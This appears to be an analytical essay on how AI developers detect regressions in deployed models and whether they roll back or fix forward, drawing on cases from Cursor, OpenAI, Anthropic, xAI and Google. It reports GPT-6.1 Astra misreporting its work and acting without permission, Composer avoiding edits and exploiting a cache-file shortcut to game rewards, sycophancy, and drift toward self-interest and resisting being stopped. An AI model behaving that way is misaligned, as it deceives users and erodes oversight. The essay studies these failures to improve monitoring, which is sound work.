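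The share of edits that stay in users' code has the same weakness if Cursor counts only the edits Composer makes. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are safe and users keep 90% of them, while the other 20 are risky and users keep 40%. Overall, users keep 80%. If Composer replaces all the risky edits with questions, the share rises to 90%, even though users lose eight edits they would have kept.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its rewards, but argue that these exploits are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is convincing for faults that annoy people, such as endless questions, but less so for faults that people like or don't notice. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward of April 2025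 probably encouraged flattery because users enjoyed it. A programmer may also keep an edit because it looks right, and discover weeks later that it contains a bug. By then Cursor may have rewarded the model for many similar edits.

Simulated training produces such faults too. During Composer 2's training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and sometimes adds rewards to counter them. Composer 2.5 found cleverer shortcuts, such as recovering part of the answer from a leftover cache file when asked to rebuild a deleted feature. Cursor found this with monitoring software that uses AI agents. We can learn little about rollback from these cases, since Cursor could correct the model before releasing it.

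### Finding the last good checkpoint

A slow fault in a live cycle can affect many releases before anyone notices it. Suppose Composer makes an edit in 60% of its responses up to checkpoint 9. A faulty reward then affects checkpoint 10, and from there each checkpoint edits 2% less often than the one before. An automatic check blocks any checkpoint whose editing rate is more than 5% below its predecessor's, so it blocks none of these. Engineers notice the problem at checkpoint 25, just over three days after checkpoint 10 at five hours per cycle.

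| Checkpoint | Editing rate | Change from previous checkpoint | Change from checkpoint 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60.0% | – | – |
| 10 | 58.8% | −2% | −2% |
| 12 | 56.5% | −2% | −6% |
| 24 | 44.3% | −2% | −26% |
| 25 | 43.4% | −2% | −28% |

The check never blocks a release because the drop in quality from one checkpoint to the next is always too small. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed one, such as checkpoint 5, would have blocked checkpoint 12. Cursor tests whether a new checkpoint is worse than the previous one, but has not said whether it also compares new checkpoints with much older ones.

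Going back one version would barely help here, since checkpoint 24 is nearly as bad as checkpoint 25. Engineers can find the last good checkpoint on a chart of the editing rate if they have been recording it. If they have not measured the fault, as might happen with careless reasoning, they have to load old checkpoints and give them the same tasks. They can test one in the middle of the series, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the start of the fault, and so on. With 25 checkpoints this takes about five rounds.

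Checkpoints become harder to tell apart as the search narrows. By the same rule of thumb, about 140 tasks per checkpoint are enough to tell checkpoint 25 from checkpoint 9, but it takes about 27,000 to tell checkpoint 10 from checkpoint 9. Engineers probably don't need to find the exact checkpoint where the fault began. If they restore checkpoint 5 to be safe, they lose only the 20 hours of good training between it and checkpoint 9. A cautious rollback loses more good training if the fault may have begun weeks ago.

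Engineers also need to have kept the old checkpoints. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but in its simulated training each update took up only a few gigabytes when Cursor stored just the differences from the previous version. To rebuild checkpoint 9 this way, engineers need an earlier complete copy and every set of differences from that copy up to checkpoint 9. Cursor has not published how long it keeps the checkpoints from its live cycle.

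Restoring checkpoint 9 would help users at once, but if the reward stayed the same, training would start to reproduce the fault, and three days later Composer could be as faulty as before. Engineers therefore have to correct the reward or pause training, whichever checkpoint they choose.

Engineers also have to keep the faulty checkpoints' data out of the next training run. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, but some responses to checkpoint 25 would arrive after the rollback, and the system might use them to train the restored model. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor labelled saved samples with the version of the model that produced them. With similar labels on live data, engineers could discard everything from checkpoints 10 to 25. But code that those checkpoints wrote would still be in users' projects, where later versions of Composer would read and build on it.

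Alternatively, engineers could correct the reward and continue training from checkpoint 25, which is closer to what Cursor describes. This would keep whatever else the model has learned in three days. But checkpoint 25 rarely attempts a risky edit, so its first batches of data would contain few examples of the behaviour it needs to relearn. Meanwhile, users would be working with a model that was recovering only gradually.

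An old checkpoint may also fit badly with newer software. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and trains the model for that alone. But Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor also keeps changing its harness and tests the changes on real users. The mismatch is unlikely to matter much for a checkpoint three days old, but after several weeks engineers might have to restore some of the old harness along with the weights.

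### What users can find out

Users have very little information when they suspect a regression. In the summer of 2026, the user jean-luc complained in *Cursor behavior changed*, on the company's forum, that within a few days Cursor had become messy, misunderstood instructions and removed a work folder. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that Auto had moved many of jean-luc's requests to a larger, new model, but did not name it because Cursor does not disclose exactly what Auto uses.

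The reply recommended choosing a specific model for consistency. That would prevent switches between models, but not necessarily between checkpoints, since several checkpoints had shared the name Composer 1.5. Cursor's "Restore Checkpoint" button restores the user's files to an earlier point in the session and does not change the model.

Another user reported in *Tab completion has gotten worse* that Tab's suggestions had become much less accurate. The reply asked for examples, the editor's version number, and roughly when the decline began, perhaps in "the last few days". If Cursor was still updating Tab as often as in 2025, three days would cover 36 to 48 checkpoints, and the version number would not show which of them made the bad suggestions.

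## How bad updates were noticed

Cursor already tracked how often Composer edited code, which is how it discovered that the model was avoiding edits. In most of the other cases so far, developers learned of the fault mainly from their users. OpenAI has had three shorter cases. It caught one fault through automated monitoring and another before release through safety tests, and it has not explained how it found the third.

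### More flags after an o4-mini update

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI reverted it because automated monitoring had detected "an increase in content flags". OpenAI did not publish the size of the increase or the kind of content involved.

A flag presumably means that a classifier marked a message as possibly breaking OpenAI's rules. The snapshot may have written more prohibited material, but longer answers alone can also produce more flags. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one paragraph in 10,000. If answers grow from five paragraphs to eight, false flags rise by 60% even though no paragraph is worse. OpenAI did not need to know which explanation was right before it reverted, because users would suffer either way.

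At least one user had probably seen the symptom. In the forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, this user recalled asking the model to rewrite its own text, repeatedly triggering flags, and giving up on the conversation, but suspected a faulty update only after reading OpenAI's notice. Monitoring software can count users who give up like this, even if they never complain.

### A thinking time lowered by mistake

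On January 10, 2026, OpenAI mistakenly lowered the Extended thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It restored the setting 25 days later, on February 4. The day before, it had also made a small cut to the Standard setting, based on testing. OpenAI does not say who noticed the error, but engineers may have found it while adjusting Standard.

Users would have had trouble recognizing this fault, because the model still reasoned before answering, only for less time, and the time it needs varies with the question. Since users preferred faster responses, the mistake could even have looked like an improvement. An automatic comparison of the intended settings with the ones in use would have revealed the difference to the company on the first day, without any statistics.

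### GPT-6.1 Astra's failed safety tests

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any customer received it. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to release the update in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the new model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

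The Wall Street Journal interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and broke the news that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of two regressions. The model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model had scored worse than its predecessor on two evaluations that covered these traits.

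Users might have been slow to discover this combination of faults. Someone who gives an agent a long task often relies on the agent's own report to learn what it did. If the report leaves out an unauthorized step, the user may find out only when something breaks.

GPT-6.1 Astra had meanwhile become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned scope and getting it to persist. An agent that never stops to ask may well finish more tasks, so a developer that measured only finished tasks could have mistaken this regression for progress.

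OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The news reports do not give the model's scores or the passing score, so outsiders cannot judge how large the regression was. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection would apply equally if OpenAI had released the model, since it would still have chosen both the tests and the passing score.

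### First signals and delays

If a developer has not published the date it recognized a fault, the time in the table runs to the date of the remedy and is therefore a maximum.

| Case | First signal | Who saw it | Release to recognition | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Absurd flattery | Users, after some testers had felt uneasy | About 3 days | Offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B test |
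| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | More content flags | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Under a week | Not published |
| Grok instructions, July 2025 | Antisemitic replies | xAI's staff and users | At most 13 hours | None reported for this code change |
| Claude serving faults, August 2025 | Complaints of worse answers | Users | About 3 to 30 days, depending on the fault | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, release to a small group |
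| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, August 2025 | Protests at the loss of GPT-4o | Users | About a day | OpenAI's evaluations, which favoured GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Not published | Not published | At most 25 days | Not published |
| Claude Code changes, March and April 2026 | Complaints of careless work | Users | At most 4 to 34 days, depending on the change | Internal evaluations, code reviews, use by employees |
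| Composer's avoidance of edits, reported March 2026 | Fewer edits | Cursor's monitoring | Not published | Presumably the evaluations of each checkpoint |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse scores on honesty and permission | OpenAI's safety testers | Before release | Improved on laziness |

How quickly a developer recognized a fault seems to have depended mostly on how obvious its symptoms were. When Grok praised Hitler, people could tell something was wrong without comparing its answers to a baseline. When Anthropic's router began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affected users saw only a drop in answer quality, and the company took about a month to find the cause.

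The last column makes pre-release checks look less useful than they are, because developers rarely publicize the bad updates that checks stop. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI cancelled a major release.

### How much data a regression needs

Even a developer that measures the right thing needs enough data to see a change. Suppose some event happens at a rate $p_1$ with the old version and $p_2$ with the new one. A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and a 20% chance of a miss, which gives the test 80% power. The number of independent observations they need for each version is then about

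$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two accepted risks. The rule of thumb for A/B tests is a rounded version of this formula.

Suppose an update raises the share of flagged conversations from 0.20% to 0.25%. The formula gives about 141,000 conversations per group, with about 282 expected flags for the old version and 352 for the new one. A service with ten million conversations a day could collect that many from a 1% rollout in a day and a half. If the update instead doubled the share to 0.40%, about 12,000 conversations per group would be enough. OpenAI has not published its figures for o4-mini, but a popular model could easily produce this much data in less than a week.

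Real conversations are not fully independent, since one user who repeatedly triggers a filter can produce dozens of flags. Engineers therefore have to count affected users as well, or adjust the calculation. They also have to allow for the number of measurements they track. If they test 20 unrelated measurements at the 5% level, they will get at least one false alarm after 64% of harmless updates.

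Offline tests rarely have enough data to detect a small drop in performance. To detect a fall in task success from 70% to 67%, a developer needs about 3,750 tasks for each version. If each task takes a coding agent an hour, testing two versions takes about 7,500 hours of agent time.

Engineers can reduce the number by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results in pairs. Only the tasks on which the versions differ then provide evidence. Suppose the new version fails 6% of the tasks that only the old one solves, counted as a share of all tasks, and solves another 3% that the old one failed. The net loss is still three points, but the engineers now need only about

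$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.06+0.03)}{0.03^2} \approx 780$$

tasks. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 43% of tasks and pairing would save almost nothing.

Randomness in the model limits this saving, because the same version may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Engineers can measure this noise with a null test, which compares a version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends such tests and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported, so a three-point fall that looks clear could be noise.

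### What a larger test cannot find

These calculations assume that the regression changes the measurement. If it doesn't, $p_1-p_2$ is zero, and no amount of data is enough to detect the regression. For example, testing GPT-4o on a million mathematics problems would not have shown that it had become sycophantic.

The problem is even worse if the fault improves the measured score. Suppose flattery raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from 10% to 10.5%. About 58,000 answers per version are enough to detect the rise. More answers would make the developer more certain that users give the new version a thumbs-up more often, and so more confident in releasing the worse model.

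Measurements of change can have similar gaps. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, defines the drift between two versions as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for a request $x$, such as answering, declining or authorizing an action. If an old agent asks before sending an email and a new one sends it without asking, the outcome type has changed and $D$ goes up. But if an old model calls a business plan risky and a new one calls it genius, both have answered, so $D$ stays the same. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the correctness of answers separately. The statistic could have helped detect one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but not GPT-4o's flattery.

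An average over many traits can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the overall score across seven traits stayed the same, but the results for two of them clearly shifted. One was self-interest, such as seeking access that a task doesn't require, and the other was willingness to let an operator stop or modify the model.

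The same work found that a model's reasoning can hide a change. The experiment used versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fine-tuned on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful advice. With reasoning switched on, models trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with it switched off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. These were small models with deliberately induced faults, so the effect may differ in commercial ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered thinking settings in early 2026, and a developer that tests a model only at a high setting could miss faults that users encounter at a lower one.

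### Watching an API from outside

Customers and researchers can run their own tests. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, which gave them some measure of the noise. Its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

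Chauvin and colleagues later criticised the study's design because it required thousands of queries and compared versions that OpenAI had openly presented as different. The study could therefore show that an upgrade had changed the model's behaviour, but not that a model had changed under a fixed name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object more generally to audits that use short answers at low temperature. Such audits mainly check which token is most likely, while users often sample tokens at random and ask for long answers.

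Gao and colleagues compare whole texts instead. They collect several completions of the same prompts from two versions and count the positions at which two completions have the same token. Suppose two completions from the old version match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the new version, but an old completion and a new one match at only 9. The estimated distance between the versions, leaving out a scaling factor, is $12+12-2\times 9=6$. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance about zero. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two groups and recalculate the distance.

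With 25 prompts and about ten completions of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level against changes such as storing the weights less precisely or adding a watermark. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published.

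The test measures how much two endpoints differ, which is only loosely related to quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, warns that a passing result covers only the samples tested and cannot prove that a reseller is serving the real model.

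Hourly monitoring has to be cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of slightly altered models to compare methods of detecting changes. They score each method by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | What it reads | AUC on small changes | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
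| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token only | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Passages of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The result for border inputs comes from a later experiment with more models, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The cheapest method works only if the provider returns token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

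Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes using border inputs, which are prompts on which the top tokens tie. They find these by sending each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later collect three new answers to each. If all three new answers to a prompt are the same, a change to the model may have broken the tie.

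An unchanged model could also give the same token three times in a row. With two tied tokens, the chance of this is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, too high for an alarm based on one prompt. If the five prompts are independent, the chance of this on all five is about 0.1%. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

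Most detections have no such confirmation. In their earlier study of 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the reading rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold should make false alarms rare, but they could not calculate an error rate for live services because they did not know when the models had changed. They found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

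*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a test on the fixed snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and a fault in the software around the test could also produce an exact zero in every run, although the researchers checked their procedure and the model's name.

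Contracts can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter independent evaluators. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one described in the provider's safety documents.

API monitoring would have missed most of the faults in this comparison. Grok's extra instructions affected only the bot on X, and GPT-5.2's thinking time changed in ChatGPT. The Claude Code faults were in the harness, so direct tests of Anthropic's API would have missed them. An hourly probe of Sonnet 4 in early August 2025 would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days, too rarely to change an average. Monitoring might have shown that GPT-4o's weights changed in April 2025, but OpenAI had announced that update.

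Businesses that build on a model can test it on their own tasks to see whether a change matters. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that businesses take between 24 hours and several weeks to detect a provider's silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block a new version if it fails a company's safety or performance standards. These gates can stop a planned move to a new snapshot, but they cannot stop the provider from changing what runs under the old name.

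### What complaints are worth

User complaints cover far more than any set of tests because users bring their own languages, files and habits to a model and notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within hours of the update, and about Claude's worse answers weeks before Anthropic could explain them.

Some people complain after every release. Suppose one update in 20 contains a serious regression, and complaints surge after 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 45 bad ones and 285 good ones would cause a surge, so the chance that an update with a surge is bad would be only 14%. That is nearly three times the 5% chance before anyone complained, which is a good reason to investigate but not to revert every time.

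Specific complaints are much stronger evidence. Suppose many users report the same odd symptom, such as Thai words in English answers, and such reports follow 40% of bad updates but only 1% of good ones. The chance of a serious regression is now about two in three. Developers can therefore learn more by sorting complaints by symptom, model and date than by counting them. They learn even more if each report records which version and servers produced the answer, as OpenAI's engineers arranged for Codex in 2025.

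Users are unlikely to report faults that they enjoy or cannot see, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an update has no such faults. People who liked GPT-4o's flattery had no reason to report it, and those it harmed most may have been the least likely to recognize the problem. Claude Code users could see that the agent had made a careless edit, but not that the harness had deleted the reasoning that would have prevented it.

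## Reverting or fixing forward

Engineers who run large websites had to choose between reverting and fixing forward long before language models. *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, part of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" if a rollout causes unexpected behaviour. The aim is to shorten recovery time.

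*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains why Google distrusts quick patches. A programmer who writes one while users are seeing errors and managers are demanding a release date is likely to make mistakes. Google had often seen hurried patches leave the original problem unfixed or make it worse. Even a patch that works creates a version that has skipped the usual testing and may expose other bugs. Google therefore considers a reasonable suspicion enough to justify a rollback, and nobody there treats a request for one as an attack on the team that made the release.

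Engineers still need to know roughly what kind of failure they have. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* describes taking a server out of use because a new release is causing errors there, then seeing the same errors half an hour later when the next server gets the release. Similarly, restoring a language model's old weights doesn't fix a fault in the router. xAI removed a suspicious line from Grok's prompt in July 2025, but later blamed other instructions.

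### When the old version is a poor refuge

The rule works best if the previous version was sound and can still run. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic, so reverting to it removed only part of the problem.

An old version may also lack a safety fix that users now need. Google allows for such needs by exempting urgent security fixes when a service has used up its permitted errors for the month and its team has to stop releasing other changes. Suppose a model update blocks a newly discovered way to get weapons instructions but also makes the model worse at arithmetic. Reverting would fix the arithmetic but let people get the instructions that way again, possibly after attackers had read about the method. The developer could avoid this if a separate classifier provided the protection, because it could keep the classifier when it restored the old weights.

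Sometimes the surrounding software has changed since the old version was in use. In Hilton's example, a release adds a column to a database, so if engineers restore the old program, it has to work with a database it was never tested on. He recommends first installing an intermediate release that has no new features but can handle both forms of the database. Engineers then change the database, and only after that release the new features. If those fail, they can return to the intermediate release without changing the database. Similarly, a developer that wants to rename an agent's tools could first release a harness that accepts both the old and new names, then release the model that uses the new ones.

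Engineers also need to trust that a rollback will work. Hilton suggests that a team that hasn't needed one for a few weeks should do one anyway, while the new version is working well, to find out what breaks. This would be expensive for a large model because the old weights need servers. If the developer has already reassigned those servers to other models, restoring the old version may take longer than repairing the new one.

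### A simple model of the choice

The following model illustrates the trade-off, though no developer is known to use it. Let $h$ be the daily harm from the fault, $b$ the daily benefit of the update's improvements, $t_r$ the days needed to revert, $t_f$ the days needed to repair, and $S$ the one-off loss from switching, including the risk that something goes wrong. Harm and benefit are measured against the old version, in the same units.

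If the developer waits for the repair, users lose $(h-b)\,t_f$ in total. If it reverts, they lose $(h-b)\,t_r$ plus $S$, and are then back where they were before the update. Assume that the repaired version arrives on day $t_f$ either way. When $t_r$ is shorter than $t_f$, reverting is better if

$$(h-b)(t_f-t_r) > S$$

Suppose $h=10$, $b=3$, $t_r=1$, $t_f=14$ and $S=20$. The left side is $7\times 13=91$, so the developer should revert. If a prompt patch quickly cuts the harm to 2, the patched update is better than the old version, and the developer should keep it until the repair is ready. Other changes to the example can also flip the answer:

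| Situation | $(h-b)(t_f-t_r)$ | Better choice when $S=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Repair takes 14 days | 7 × 13 = 91 | Revert |
| Prompt patch cuts harm to 2 | −1 × 13 = −13 | Fix forward |
| Prompt patch cuts harm only to 5 | 2 × 13 = 26 | Revert, narrowly |
| No patch, but repair takes 3 days | 7 × 2 = 14 | Fix forward |
| Each 3-day repair works half the time | 7 × 5 = 35 | Revert |

The last row uses the average repair time, which is six days if engineers need two attempts on average. Hilton's argument against hurried patches is largely about this case, since a programmer who promises a fix in three days is usually counting only the first attempt.

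$h$ is the hardest number to estimate. A developer has usually measured an update's benefits before release but learns about its harm from scattered complaints, so it will tend to underestimate the case for reverting. A daily average also hides the difference between a million slightly worse answers and a few disastrous ones. In April 2025, OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt and then reverted the update anyway, which makes sense if it doubted that the patch had removed the most dangerous flattery.

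The drawbacks of switching versions matter most when the fault is mild. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* advises engineers to accept a risky remedy only for a severe outage. Two OpenAI decisions in June 2025 fit this advice. The company began to revert the o4-mini snapshot over content flags. The next day, it announced an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode and warned that tone and pitch might sometimes vary unexpectedly. It released the upgrade despite this regression and expected to improve the audio over time. Users also sometimes heard gibberish or sounds resembling advertisements, but reverting would not have fixed this because the older version had the same problem.

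### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

Google twice chose to fix forward with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It released the model on March 25, 2025 as a free experiment, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, and on April 4 as a paid preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On May 6 it released a new preview whose name ended in `05-06` and began sending requests for the `03-25` preview to the new version, according to Google's API changelog.

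Kilpatrick (2025) announced Google's redirect in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, telling developers that the March name now pointed to the new version at the same price and that they did not have to do anything. The update was better at building websites and at function calling, in which a model outputs a request for a program to run a tool. Google had released it a couple of weeks early so that developers could try it before the company's annual conference.

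Many developers had assumed that a dated model name would always refer to the same model. In a long thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one of them posted an API response naming the May version, although they had requested the March one. They had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code.

Users in the thread found that they could still reach the March model through the free experimental name, until Google paused free access, citing high demand. One of them then tested Google's Vertex AI by sending identical requests to the March and May previews at temperature zero and comparing the texts, token probabilities and token counts. The two previews' outputs differed, and the March preview's matched those of the earlier experimental model. Google was therefore still running the old weights for some customers, and could probably have restored them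 for everyone else if it had enough servers.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the two versions on eleven tests:

| Test | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% | +5.2 |
| Editing code (Aider, whole files) | 74.0% | 76.5% | +2.5 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.8% | 63.2% | −0.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% | −3.7 |
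| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 84.0% | 83.0% | −1.0 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 18.8% | 17.8% | −1.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.9% | 50.8% | −2.1 |
| Visual reasoning (MMMU) | 81.7% | 79.6% | −2.1 |
| Understanding images (Vibe-Eval) | 69.4% | 65.6% | −3.8 |
| Long texts (MRCR, 128,000 tokens) | 94.5% | 93.0% | −1.5 |
| Several languages (Global MMLU Lite) | 89.8% | 88.6% | −1.2 |

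Google summed this up as similar performance in most areas and a significant improvement in code. Scores fell on all eight tests that don't involve code. Most of the drops are small enough to be noise, and the second largest, in mathematics, amounts to about one problem in 30. But if the model had not really changed in those areas and the tests were independent, the chance of all eight scores falling would be only 1 in 256.

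Outside measurements show the same pattern, but less clearly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the March version scores 144.6 and the May version 143.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference alone is weak evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) also reports that the May version did worse than the March version on some of its tests.

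Developers described more serious problems. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, they complained of slower answers, more hallucinations and a model that sometimes skipped its reasoning. One company's internal tests had begun to fail, and a developer who compared legal texts found that a working product had broken. Others missed how readily the March model corrected them. Techzine reported that a developer of an app for people seeking help at a vulnerable time had asked Google to restore settings that let the app handle sensitive content. Not everyone found the new version worse, and one critic conceded that it followed instructions better.

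The redirect also made the regression harder to demonstrate, because anyone who tested the March model under its old paid name was now testing the May model. On a public test of how well models remember long fiction, the March model had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens, according to a user in the thread. After May 6, the March and May previews scored almost the same, and only the experimental name still gave the higher score.

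A full rollback would have lost the May version's better coding and function calling, as well as its gains on four of Google's five automated safety measures. The fifth, multilingual safety, had slipped slightly. Compared with an older Gemini model, the March version scored 4.3% higher for following instructions while staying safe, and the May version 10.9% higher. Google could have kept both versions available by letting the March name keep reaching the March model for a few months, which is roughly what the thread's users wanted. According to the thread's title, a formal reply took eight days. In it, Google promised to take the feedback on dated names into account but did not offer to restore the old model.

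### What the June version repaired

Google released its next preview on June 5, thirty days after the May version. It said it had responded to feedback by improving the model's style and structure, and that the model could be more creative. Artificial Analysis found that the June version fixed the earlier regressions and brought significant improvements. The June version scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the March version, though again the ranges overlap.

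The new version also gained 24 points on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On the usual Elo scale, its expected share of wins against the May version would be

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-24/400}} \approx 53\%$$

So even after a clear improvement on this ranking, the old version still wins almost half of the comparisons, which makes the mixed reception less surprising.

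Some developers found the June version better than the March one, but many who replied to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) wanted to keep the May version. One said the June model thought for only a third to half as long, even at the highest setting. Another, who had used the May model to produce structured data for security work, reported that the June model invented material unrelated to the task. One team had no particular complaint about quality but still expected to spend thousands of dollars repeating its tests.

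People who were happy with the June model had little reason to join that discussion, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problems were. Still, a better average score does not help developers whose prompts worked only with the earlier model. They had adapted to the version that other developers complained about in May, and Google's fix made the model worse for them.

Google had planned to retire the May version on June 19, but postponed this to June 26 because of the feedback. By then it had released a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) describes as unchanged from the June preview. From June 26, Google answered requests for both the March and May previews with this stable version. A developer who had used the paid March preview's name since April had therefore received three different models in twelve weeks. In *Has version 05-06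 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed that the May model's answers had become less detailed and correctly guessed that Google had replaced it.

### Repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI had also repaired an unpopular model with a newer version. Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". When they asked for a program, it might write only an outline and leave the rest to them. On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to finish such tasks more often. Going back to the original GPT-4 would have meant giving up GPT-4 Turbo's lower price and much longer context window. Those were large benefits to lose over a fault that users could sometimes get around by asking again.

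In October 2026, OpenAI again addressed flattery in ChatGPT, this time with a new update rather than a rollback. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the October 29 notice, which announced that GPT-6 would give more concise answers with less "overly flattering language". The update went to Free, Go and signed-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model they switch to after reaching their GPT-6 message limit. OpenAI did not change these subscribers' main GPT-6 model, so the plans had probably been using different versions under the same name.

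OpenAI did not say when the flattery began or how it was measured. If GPT-6 had been too flattering since its launch, OpenAI had no earlier version of GPT-6 without the fault to restore. OpenAI had also removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, though it still offered the model through the API. Bringing GPT-5.5 back to ChatGPT would have meant losing GPT-6's other improvements. The flattery also seems to have been much milder than in April 2025, when people posted absurd examples within hours, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

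OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and unauthorized actions, kept customers on GPT-6 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead. It therefore fixed the faults, or at least replaced the model, before customers were exposed to them. In the simple model, this is a rollback with almost no delay or switching cost, so it is worth doing whenever the new version would do more harm than good. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for the improvements, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released 6.1.

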